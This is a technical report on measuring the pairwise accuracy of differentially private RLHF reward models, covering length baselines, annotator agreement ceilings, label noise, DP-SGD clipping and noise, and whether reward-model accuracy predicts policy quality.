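A reward model with random weights scores 50% on average, but a single one can score far from that. Reversing the sign of every weight in a linear head reverses the order of every pair, so for each random head that scores 58%, there is an equally likely one that scores 42%.

Trained models can also score below 50%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, reports that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness do much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. A score on HH-RLHF therefore depends on how many helpfulness and harmlessness pairs the test set contains.

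The length rule, which picks the response with more tokens, is a harder baseline to beat than guessing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports that the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs, although the accuracies it lists for each group of pairs imply a share closer to 56%. The rule would therefore come within a few points of the 59% accuracy of Cho and Sun's private reward model. Their model may have learned much more than length, but that accuracy isn't enough to establish it.

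Splitting the test pairs by length would help show how much a score depends on response length. The ordinary Gemma2-9B reward model scored 81% on pairs where the chosen response was longer and 48% where the rejected one was, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper's method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then penalizes the reward model for matching that prediction. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on pairs with a longer rejected response from 57% to 66%, while overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%.

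Length is a strong baseline on other data too. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The length rule got 59.8%, beating five of the trained reward models tested, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 59.3%. But nearly equal scores can come from very different judgements. Where users had preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron got 62.7%, the best result of any model, and the length rule got 6.1%.

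A reward model that only measures length can look successful even after it is used to train a policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

Accuracy based on log-probability starts below 50%. All 14 language models that Chen and colleagues tested ranked less than 47% of the helpfulness pairs correctly by total log-probability, because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their totals. Gemma-7B-IT, a larger relative of Cho and Sun's reference policy, Gemma-2B-IT, got 46.7%. If Gemma-2B-IT scores about the same on Cho and Sun's pairs, private training raised their DP-DPO policy's accuracy by about five points, even though the policy beats guessing by only two.

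Even without differential privacy, the log-probability score is hard to raise. Chen and colleagues trained three models on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO and found that training rarely corrected a wrong ranking. They also proved that a small ranking error in the reference policy can be very hard for DPO to correct. DP-DPO's 52% is therefore partly due to the measure, and an ordinary reward model's 70% is not a fair target.

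### What ordinary reward models reach

The ordinary reward models were trained on 30,000 preference pairs, close to the 32,000 Cho and Sun used. However, they were much larger and started from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. Model size, the frozen features, the 256-token limit and the privacy noise could each explain part of the gap of 7 to 11 points between the ordinary models and the private one.

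A difference of a few points can cover most of the available range. On the Chatbot Arena data, the best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested scored 66.6%, less than seven points above the length rule. A group of large language models judging together scored 68.6%. No model in the comparison came near 100%, so a score that looks mediocre on a scale from 0 to 100 may be a good one.

### How often people agree

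These ceilings are low mainly because people disagree about which response is better. When Anthropic researchers labeled about 320 of the test pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of them. Bai and colleagues, who had selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement on labels, call this level of agreement poor compared with similar projects.

A reward model can score above 63%, so that figure isn't a ceiling. Bai and colleagues' reward models matched the crowdworkers' labels more often than the researchers did, because the models were trained to predict those labels. About 20 prolific workers supplied some 80% of the data at one stage of the collection, so a model had many examples from which to learn their habits.

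Agreement between two people also understates how well a model could do, because both people make errors. Suppose that each pair has a majority view, and that each person independently matches it with probability q. Two people then agree with probability

A = q² + (1 − q)²

and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two people agree on A = 63% of pairs, q is about 75%, so a model that always gave the majority view would match about 75% of the labels. This estimate is rough because the agreement rate, measured on 320 pairs, has a standard error of 2.7 points, which puts q between about 70% and 80%. The estimate also assumes that researchers and crowdworkers are equally reliable.

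Agreement varies with the task and the labeling instructions. The student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. By the same formula, the ceilings would be 82% and 92%.

What counts as a good score also depends on the options annotators are given. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public could call two responses equally good. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred a response and the other called a tie. HH-RLHF leaves out comparisons where the worker chose the weakest preference, which probably removes many close calls and makes the remaining labels easier to predict.

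Disagreement on HH-RLHF affects a lot of research. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, counts more than 200 models trained on it.

### The ceiling under Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model leads to an exact ceiling. Suppose two responses have true rewards that differ by g. A labeler picks the better one with probability σ(|g|) and the worse one otherwise. A reward model has to rank one of them higher. If it picks the truly better response, it matches the label with probability σ(|g|), and if it picks the other, with probability 1 − σ(|g|), which is never larger. Over n pairs, the best expected accuracy is therefore

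ceiling = (1/n) · Σᵢ σ(|gᵢ|)

If the true rewards in every pair differ by 0.5, the maximum accuracy is 62%, even with perfect knowledge of those rewards. The maximum is 88% if every gap is 2, and 75% if half the pairs have each gap. An accuracy of 59% would be close to the maximum when every gap is 0.5 but poor when every gap is 2.

An ordinary reward model reached 70% on about 5,000 pairs, so the ceiling for those pairs can't be much below 70%. A ceiling of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85 if all gaps are equal. Cho and Sun's score is therefore unlikely to be near the limit for HH-RLHF as a whole, although cutting the texts to 256 tokens may have lowered the limit for their version of the dataset.

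Nobody can observe the true gaps, but a developer can use a trained model's margins instead. Averaging σ(|margin|) gives the model's predicted accuracy, which may differ from its actual accuracy. For the five invented pairs earlier, the predicted accuracy is 70% and the actual accuracy was 60%. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against margin and found that models trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

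A reward model's average confidence can match its average accuracy even if its confidence is no lower on controversial pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models give similar margins whether or not annotators agree on a pair. Margins are therefore a poor substitute for several human labels per pair, which would allow a direct estimate of the accuracy ceiling.

The highest achievable accuracy also depends on the responses being compared. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on pairs where both responses had high rewards. One reason is that such responses tend to be close in quality. Accuracy will therefore often be lower on a test set of good answers from a recent policy than on HH-RLHF, even if the reward model is equally useful.

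### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels can also be wrong by design. If a developer protects them with randomized response, which flips some labels at random, a reward model's correct rankings will sometimes count as wrong and its incorrect rankings as right.

Let a be the accuracy on the true labels and p the share of test labels that are still correct. The model matches the recorded label in two cases: both are right, or both are wrong. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors,

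measured accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(a − 1/2)

The noise pulls every score towards 50%. At ε = 1, randomized response leaves 73.1% of labels unflipped, so 2p − 1 is 0.462. A reward model with a true accuracy of 70% then scores

0.5 + 0.462 · 0.2 = 59.2%

This is almost exactly what Cho and Sun's private reward model scored, but the match is a coincidence, because they tested on the original labels. A developer who reports 59% needs to say which kind of label the model was tested on.

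Since p is public, the developer can reverse the calculation:

estimated true accuracy = 1/2 + (measured accuracy − 1/2) / (2p − 1)

The division also magnifies random error. The table gives the effect for a true accuracy of 70% and 8,000 test pairs:

| Privacy of the test labels | Labels still correct | Measured accuracy | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 70.0% | 0.5 points |
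| ε = 2 | 88% | 65.2% | 0.7 points |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 59.2% | 1.2 points |
| ε = 0.5 | 62% | 54.9% | 2.3 points |

To get the error at ε = 0.5 back down to half a point, the developer would need about 20 times as many pairs.

The correction is valid for randomized response because the coin flips don't depend on the text. Human mistakes can depend on it. Bai and colleagues note that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on the same workers' choices may learn to reward such links too, and so match the mistaken labels. In that case the measured accuracy can be too high, and applying the correction would raise it further.

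### Is a gap of 0.76 points real?

Even with correct labels, a test set is only a sample. For an accuracy a on n independent pairs, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

which is 0.55 points for 59% on 8,000 pairs. A 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 points on either side. Bai and colleagues' conversations typically contain about four comparisons each, so the pairs aren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

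If Cho and Sun had tested their ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 models on separate sets of 8,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 0.78 points, and a gap of 0.76 points could easily be due to chance.

Cho and Sun's standard deviations across seeds, 0.51 to 0.71 points, are about what drawing new test pairs would produce with the same model. They stored the reference policy's log-probabilities for the training pairs separately for each seed, which suggests that each seed used a new train-test split. If so, much of the variation between seeds may come from the test pairs rather than the privacy noise.

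Testing both models on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate sets. The difference in accuracy then depends only on the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first model alone is right on b of the n pairs and the second alone is right on c, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. McNemar's test is based on the same idea.

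A gap of 0.76 points means that one model ranks about 61 more of the 8,000 pairs correctly than the other. If the two models disagree on 800 pairs, the standard error is 0.35 points, and the gap is a little over two standard errors. If they disagree on 2,400 pairs, the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. The published averages don't include the number of disagreements, so a reader can't calculate the standard error for Cho and Sun's models.

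A paired test compares only two particular models, and two DP-SGD runs with the same ε will usually score differently. To attribute a difference in accuracy to ε, a developer needs several runs at each value, ideally all scored on the same test pairs.

### Publishing a score on private pairs

The noise that protects confidential test pairs when a developer publishes a score is usually Laplace noise, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/s) for a chosen scale s. Changing one of n pairs moves the accuracy by at most 1/n, which changes the density of any published value by a factor of at most e^(1/(ns)). Setting

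s = 1/(nε)

makes this factor e^ε, as differential privacy requires with δ = 0.

For 8,000 pairs, the noise scale is only 0.125 percentage points even at ε = 0.1, well below the sampling error of 0.55 points. This noise adds far less error than randomizing the labels, which more than doubles the standard error at ε = 1. However, someone has to hold the true labels to compute the score.

Protecting people instead of pairs can require much more noise. If 20 workers supplied 80% of a test set of 8,000 pairs, each would have contributed 320 pairs on average and could move the accuracy by 4 points. The noise at ε = 1 would then need a scale of at least 4 points, which would make the score nearly useless. A test set with one pair per person avoids this problem.

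More detailed results also need more noise. Nine scores on the same pairs, such as three privacy budgets with three seeds each, have to share the total ε. If that total is 1, the noise scale rises to 0.11 points. An accuracy for a subgroup of 100 pairs needs a noise scale of 1 point.

For a paired test, the developer can release noisy versions of the counts b and c. Changing one pair can lower one count by 1 and raise the other by 1, so each count needs noise of scale 2/ε. A list of which pairs the model got right would reveal much more, because anyone with the reward model and the texts could compute how the model ranks each pair and deduce the private label.

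### What tuning costs

Developers usually try several learning rates, clipping limits and numbers of passes over the data, then keep the version with the best score. This selection can inflate the reported score, and the repeated training can reveal more about the private data.

When a developer picks the model with the best test score, that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good models, each with a standard error of 0.55 points. If their errors were independent, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about one point on average, which is more than the accuracy gap between Cho and Sun's strictest and loosest privacy budgets. Errors on a shared test set are correlated, so the actual excess would be smaller. Scoring the chosen model on a fresh test set removes it.

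Every run trains on the same private pairs, so the privacy losses of 20 runs with ε = 1 can add up to a total ε of 20, even if the developer publishes only one model. For example, suppose that a run scores below 59% with probability 10% if a certain record is in the training data and 27% if it isn't. A single run with ε = 1 permits this difference because the ratio, 2.7, is less than e. But the probability that all 20 runs score below 59% differs by a factor of 2.7^20, and anyone who sees a best score below 59% can infer that all 20 did.

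Choosing the number of training runs at random can limit the privacy loss from selecting the best model. After each run, the developer stops with a fixed probability and, on stopping, releases only the best model so far. If each run is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the released model is 3ε-differentially private, however many runs take place. This guarantee requires that the scores used for selection come from public pairs or are covered by each run's privacy guarantee, and that the developer keeps the other models and the number of runs secret. DP-SGD has a positive δ, which makes the exact bound more complicated.

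The ε that Cho and Sun report is the privacy budget for one training run. That does no harm with a public dataset, but if a hospital repeated their experiment on patients' conversations, its ε would have to account for every run whose result influenced what it released. The hospital could avoid most of this extra privacy loss by choosing the settings on public data such as HH-RLHF and training only once on its own data, though the best settings for one dataset may not suit the other.

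## How does privacy noise change the score?

Privacy noise lowers pairwise accuracy when it makes a reward model reverse pairs that it would otherwise have ordered correctly. Most of these are close pairs. Other reversals correct mistakes, so accuracy falls by much less than the share of pairs reversed. How many points of accuracy Cho and Sun's reward model lost to the noise is still unknown, because several other causes could have kept its score near 59% at every privacy budget they tried.

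### Flipped labels weaken the signal

Suppose people prefer the first of two responses with probability P, and randomized response keeps each label with probability p. The recorded labels then favour the first response with probability

1/2 + (2p − 1)(P − 1/2), where 2p − 1 = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

Privacy noise in the training labels pulls preferences toward 50%, and the reward model has to learn from these weakened preferences. At ε = 1, the noise multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 0.46, so an 88% preference looks like a 68% one. Noise in the test labels would shrink measured accuracy toward 50% by the same factor, but it would not affect what the model learns.

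A model trained on flipped labels without correcting for the flips learns margins that are too small. At ε = 1, true margins of 1, 2 and 4 appear as 0.43, 0.74 and 0.96, and no margin can appear larger than 1. The order within each pair stays the same, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, flipped labels wouldn't lower pairwise accuracy. But a linear head can't shrink large margins more than small ones, so its best fit may put some pairs in the wrong order.

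Chowdhury and colleagues remove this distortion with a corrected loss. Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the usual loss, where m is the margin in favour of the response that the recorded label names. They minimize

p · ℓ(m) − (1 − p) · ℓ(−m)

The average of this expression over the random flips is 2p − 1 times the usual loss on the true label, so the same parameters minimize both.

The correction reduces precision. For a pair with a margin of 0 at ε = 1, the usual loss on the true label pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.5. When labels are randomly flipped, an unflipped label still pushes the margin up by 0.5, but a flipped one pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is 0.73 · 0.5 − 0.27 · 0.5 = 0.23, or 46% of the original. The correction restores the average by dividing by 0.46, but this also raises the strength of every push to 1.08, including those in the wrong direction. PrivDPO's coefficients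 of 0.88 and −1.28 in the earlier example follow from the same correction.

For the corrected loss, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the typical error in the margins of the training pairs is at most a constant times

(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of pairs. They also prove that no method with local label privacy can improve on this by more than a constant factor, as long as features and weights stay within fixed limits. The constant grows exponentially with the largest possible margin, so the bound is useful for comparing privacy budgets but can't predict an accuracy.

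Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, a developer can express the cost of privacy as a loss of data. Wu and colleagues call the result the effective sample size. For 32,000 pairs it works out as follows:

| ε | Share of the signal that remains | Factor by which the error grows | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.1 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 46% | 2.2 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 76% | 1.3 | 18,600 |

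At ε = 0.1, the 38,821 training pairs in Wu and colleagues' experiment were about as informative as 97 pairs without privacy noise, so their policy predictably did no better than the SFT model at that budget.

If the developer holds the true labels, adding noise once can protect all of them. Chowdhury and colleagues do this with objective perturbation, which adds one random linear term to the total training loss. The error due to privacy then falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for randomized response. For 32,000 pairs, this difference alone would make the error 179 times smaller. However, the bound for objective perturbation also contains an extra √d, which is 45 for a head on Gemma's features, and a term for δ that removes most of the remaining advantage, so the two bounds are similar at this size. In simulations with five features, where √d is small, objective perturbation had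 a clearly lower error than randomized response.

### Clipping and noise do different damage

DP-SGD introduces error through random noise and clipping. The noise has an average of zero, so it makes the result less precise without biasing it. Clipping causes a bias that averaging more updates doesn't remove.

Clipping can move training away from the optimum even before noise is added. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and four pairs give gradients of 3, −1, −1 and −1. The gradients sum to zero, so training has reached the optimum. A clipping limit of 1 reduces the 3 to 1, which changes the sum to −2, so the next step moves the parameter away from the optimum.

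*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that DP-SGD can't avoid this bias in the worst case. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) shows that larger batches reduce the sampling error but leave the bias unchanged. A higher clipping limit reduces the bias, but the noise rises in proportion to the limit. In the bounds of *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025), the noise terms also grow with the number of parameters, while the bias terms do not.

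The bias also appears in practice. On two datasets, *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) found that the gap between the clipped and true average gradients widened as training converged, so the model settled away from the optimum. But the worst case may be rare, since *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) points out that DP-SGD often works well with a small clipping limit.

Cho and Sun chose to privatize the reward model because they expect clipping to do less harm there. With a linear head, the gradient for one pair is

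−(1 − σ(m)) · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected)

where φ is the feature vector of a response. The factor 1 − σ(m) lies between 0 and 1, so the gradient is never longer than the feature difference. This is where the limit of 2L mentioned earlier comes from, with L the greatest length of a feature vector.

Policy training has no such limit on gradient length. The gradients in DPO and PPO contain the gradient of log π, which equals the gradient of π divided by π, and Cho and Sun argue that this ratio can grow without bound as π approaches zero. PPO's own clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits changes in the policy's probabilities, not the length of the gradient.

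A small probability is not enough to cause large gradients, however, because language models compute probabilities with a softmax function, which makes the gradient of π shrink along with π. The gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores has a norm of at most √2. Policy gradients can still be very large, because they sum one such term for each token in the response, and backpropagation through the network can magnify each term.

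Private policy training can still work when the reward is clear. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, a small Qwen model learned from automatically checked answers to mathematics problems. At ε = 8, it kept 85–90% of the improvement from non-private training. Tightening the privacy budget eightfold lowered the MATH benchmark score by up to 1.2 points, a large drop given that the reward signal had added only 2.65.

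Cho and Sun's language-model experiment may also have involved more clipping than their argument assumes. They don't report how many gradients exceeded the clipping limit of 1.0. Gemma's last layer rescales its 2,048 features to a root mean square of 1, which gives a vector of length about 45, and then multiplies the features by learned weights. At the start of training, when all margins are near 0, a pair's gradient is longer than 1.0 if its feature vectors are more than 2 apart. This is probably true of most pairs, unless the learned weights shrink the vectors a great deal.

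With a linear head, clipping can shrink a pair's gradient but can't change its direction. Under heavy clipping, badly misordered pairs would have no more influence on the update than slightly misordered ones. This might lower accuracy or make little difference, and only a run without clipping could show which.

### Which pairs change order

A simplified model of the noise illustrates which pairs are at risk. Suppose a developer trains a linear head without privacy and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each weight. The noise changes a pair's margin by a random amount with standard deviation s · ‖φ_chosen − φ_rejected‖. The order of the pair flips if this change is larger than the margin and has the opposite sign, which happens with probability

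Φ( −|margin| / (s · ‖φ_chosen − φ_rejected‖) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, derived the equivalent formula for ordinary yes-or-no classifiers.

A flip lowers accuracy only if the model had ordered the pair correctly. If it was right on a share a of the pairs in some group and each flips with probability f, its new accuracy on the group is

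1/2 + (1 − 2f)(a − 1/2)

The table applies this to three groups of equal size. The accuracies without noise are invented, but they rise with the margin, as they do for real reward models.

| Margin divided by the noise in the margin | Pairs that flip | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 55% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 62% | 58.2% |
| 2 | 2% | 75% | 73.9% |
| All pairs | 16% | 64% | 61.3% |

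The noise changes the order of one pair in six, yet accuracy falls by less than three points. Most of these flips occur in close pairs, where the model without noise was not much better than guessing. Two private models can therefore have almost the same accuracy but disagree about many pairs. If noise flips a given pair with probability 16%, two separately trained models disagree about it 27% of the time.

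Kulynych and colleagues showed this kind of disagreement by training 5,000 private classifiers on the same artificial data. All of them were at least 72% accurate, but the region where their predictions differed grew as ε fell. On real data, some demographic groups had more of these unstable predictions than others.

How easily privacy noise flips the ranking of a pair depends on the pair's features as well as its margin. The noise in the margin grows with the distance between the two responses' feature vectors, so the ranking of a pair with very different vectors and a margin of 1 can flip more easily than that of a pair with similar vectors and a margin of 0.3.

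Errors on different pairs are also correlated, because the model scores every pair with the same noisy weights. If the noise raises the weights on features that track length, the model will favour longer responses throughout the test set, and a policy trained on its rewards can exploit that. Testing on more pairs doesn't average this error out, but testing several separately trained models does.

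DP-SGD is more complicated than this illustration because it adds noise at every update. Later updates partly correct the earlier noise, mainly in directions where the training pairs differ a lot, so the remaining noise is larger in some directions than in others. Kulynych and colleagues found DP-SGD too complex for an exact formula and estimated its effect by retraining.

### What the theory predicts for 32,000 pairs

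Cho and Sun prove an upper bound on the suboptimality gap of the policy derived from the private reward model. Without constants and logarithms, it is

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²)

The term ηd/n is the error from limited data, which a non-private reward model would have too, and the other term is the cost of privacy. The bound requires four assumptions:

- The records are independent, both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
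- The true reward is a weighted sum of the frozen features, and these have limited length.
- The feature differences vary in every direction, with an average squared size of at least λ in each.
- No policy under consideration makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy does.

The proof shows that the gap is at most a constant times η times the average squared error of the rewards. This error comes from limited data, which contribute d/n, and from the noise added for privacy. One record among n can move the fitted weights by an amount of order 1/n, so hiding that record requires noise of order 1/(nε) on each weight. Squaring this noise and summing over the d weights gives d/(n²ε²).

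Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound. For ε up to 1 and enough data, no private method can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times the larger of d/n and min(1/(nε), d/(n²ε²)), again leaving out logarithms. The two bounds match once n exceeds d/ε, which is about 4,100 pairs for Gemma's head at ε = 0.5.

With n = 32,000, d = 2,049 and ε = 0.5, the term for limited data is 0.064 and the privacy term is 0.000008, both before multiplying by η. The privacy term is 8,000 times smaller, but this isn't good evidence that the noise hardly matters, because the figures leave out constants and logarithms that must be important. If they weren't important, noise at ε = 0.5 would stop dominating once a dataset had more than 1/ε² = 4 pairs, which isn't credible.

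The proof divides the data term by λ but the privacy term by λ². Since λ can't exceed 4L²/d, this makes the privacy term at least 500 times larger relative to the data term. The logarithms that the formula leaves out multiply the privacy term by up to about 5,500. Together, these factors could more than cancel the ratio of 8,000. But both factors are part of an upper bound, so they don't prove that the noise was harmful either.

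Cho and Sun's synthetic experiment also suggests a large hidden factor. With 1,000 pairs, seven features and η = 1, the gap was about 0.043 at ε = 1 and 0.020 at ε = 2. If the gap is the sum of a fixed part due to limited data and a privacy part proportional to 1/ε², the fixed part is 0.012 and the privacy part at ε = 1 is 0.031. Privacy then contributes 2.5 times as much to the gap as limited data, whereas the bare formula gives a ratio of one thousandth. This is a rough fit to two averages, but it implies that the formula understates the relative effect of privacy by a factor of about 2,500 in that setting.

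The theorem also requires at least (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ) pairs, where ρ is the probability that the bound fails. Given the limit on λ, that is at least 125,000 pairs for a head of this size, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiment with 32,000.

### Noise or frozen features?

Cho and Sun attribute the gain of only 0.76 points between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 to a capacity ceiling, meaning that a linear head can't extract information that the frozen features don't contain, even with less noise. Their theorem can't be used to test this explanation because it assumes that the features can represent the true reward perfectly.

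The explanation is plausible, but any factor that doesn't depend on ε would produce equally flat scores. Such factors include the limited number of training pairs, truncation at 256 tokens, disagreement among labelers, and the clipping limit, which was the same at every privacy budget. DP-DPO's scores were even flatter, although it trained far more parameters.

The noise may also have changed much less than ε. When each update uses only a small share of the data, a small increase in noise can tighten the privacy guarantee considerably. For Anthropic's preference data, Gao and Yang list a noise scale of 0.62 at ε = 1 and 0.41 at ε = 8, so raising ε eightfold reduced the noise by only about a third. Cho and Sun used about 0.2% of their data per update and don't report their noise scales.

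The estimated loss of accuracy depends on how much the noise fell between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2. Suppose the loss is proportional to the noise. If the noise fell by three quarters, the gain of 0.76 points implies that noise still lowered accuracy by 0.25 points at ε = 2, and a head without noise would score 59.9%. If the noise fell by only a third, the remaining loss was 1.5 points and the score without noise would be 61.2%. Both scores are well below the 66% to 70% of ordinary reward models, so noise probably explains only a small part of that gap. However, the gain of 0.76 points is itself uncertain. The true loss could also be larger if the noise had already destroyed most of the signal, because accuracy would then respond only weakly to changes in the noise.

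A linear head on frozen features can score above 60%. Gao and Yang trained a linear reward model on vectors from a public embedding model and got 66% on Anthropic's data, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They don't state a privacy budget for this comparison, and they had up to 160,800 training pairs, five times as many as Cho and Sun. Gemma's features may be less suitable for the task, or the head trained on them may have needed more data.

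A few additional training runs would separate these explanations:

| Train this model | Compare it with | The difference shows the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| Head with clipping but no noise | Private head | noise |
| Head with neither clipping nor noise | Head with clipping but no noise | clipping |
| Model with more trainable layers, neither clipping nor noise | Head with neither clipping nor noise | frozen features |
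| Head with neither clipping nor noise, 128,000 pairs | The same head, 32,000 pairs | limited data |

If the head trained without clipping or noise scored about 60%, private training would have barely lowered the score, and the features, the data or the shortened texts would be limiting it. If that head scored 66%, clipping and noise together would have lowered the score by more than six points.

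## Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

In best-of-N sampling, a more accurate reward model usually picks better responses. The link is weaker in reinforcement learning, where accuracy beyond a moderate level often brings no improvement, and even a very accurate reward model can fail if it comes from a different line of models than the policy. This evidence comes from reward models trained without differential privacy. The closest substitute for evidence on private ones is an experiment with deliberately flipped labels.

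### The same reward models in two uses

Malik and colleagues checked whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict results in both uses. For best-of-N, a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven public tests, which include mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per question. The benchmark scores and the resulting test scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. (This measure is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.)

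Two features of the design favour a high correlation. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of them right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The 113 reward models also differed widely in quality. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, narrowing the spread of benchmark scores to a fraction k of its original width changes a correlation r to

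k·r / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

By this calculation, a correlation of r = 0.87 falls to 0.40 when the spread is a quarter as wide and to 0.17 when it is a tenth as wide. Private reward models that differ only in ε can have very similar accuracies. The three accuracies that Cho and Sun report lie within 0.76 points of each other, so the correlation of 0.87 is little help in choosing among those three models.

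Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, using 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table lists seven of the runs. Its third column is pairwise accuracy on the human choices from Chatbot Arena, which is closer to this report's measure than the benchmark's own score is.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
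|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, two datasets | 68.0 | 62.9% | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, high learning rate, one pass | 55.5 | 62.5% | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 59.5% | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 62.2% | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 50.9% | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 36.2% | 20.8 | 38.0 |
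| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 63.2% | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The first three rows belong to a group of nine reward models that share the policy's lineage and whose training prompts resemble those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score. Across these nine, accuracy on the human pairs correlates at 0.90 with the best-of-16 score but only at 0.12 with the PPO score.

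There were only nine runs, and their scores differed by at most 1.2 points, so random variation between PPO runs could explain much of their ranking. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each reward model's training, which hides any later decline. The plateau may also be due to the policy or the data rather than the rewards, since DPO training on the same preference data reached a similar 60.3.

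The third row is encouraging for private reward models, because a reward model with 59.5% accuracy on human pairs trained a policy about as well as one with 62.9%. Cho and Sun's private model scored 59.4%, but on different pairs, so its similar score doesn't show that it would train a policy equally well.

The first reward model with flipped labels got 62.2% on the human pairs, almost as much as the best models, yet its policy reached only 56.4. Its benchmark score of 41.4 was a better sign that the policy would be weak. The worst of the three got 36%, which is so far below chance that most of its labels must have been reversed. Randomized response doesn't reverse that many, because it always keeps more than half the labels on average.

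The reward model in the last row has the highest benchmark score of the 17 and the best best-of-16 result, but with PPO it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Its base, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, comes from the same original model as Tulu but had different later training. Two other reward models built on Llama Instruct also did poorly. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Two Tulu-based reward models trained on different prompts did somewhat better, at 57.0 and 58.5, but stayed below the plateau.

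Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model. This advice is hard to follow when the preference data are private, because only the data holder can train a new reward model for a different policy, and each new run uses more of the privacy budget. Cho and Sun avoid the mismatch in their experiment by using Gemma-2B-IT for both the reward model and the policy.

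### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to a test of label-level privacy, although they were not studying privacy. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Randomized response also flips labels, and one of the flip rates they used, 15%, corresponds to an ε of about 1.7.

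True human rewards are unobservable, so each of the ten reward models took a turn as the standard of quality, while the other nine were the imperfect models under test. This gave 90 combinations. In each, accuracy was the share of response pairs that the tested model and the standard ordered the same way. Wen and colleagues then optimized one policy for the tested model and another for the standard, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the first policy achieved:

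(R_tested − R_start) / (R_standard − R_start)

Here R is a policy's average reward according to the standard. If the starting policy gets 1, the policy optimized for the standard gets 3, and the policy optimized for the tested model gets 2.2, the result is 0.6.

Accuracy predicted policy quality better for best-of-N than for PPO. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO. If there are no ties, the more accurate of two randomly chosen reward models gives the better policy with probability (1 + τ)/2, which is about 83% for best-of-N and 73% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to policies of very different quality.

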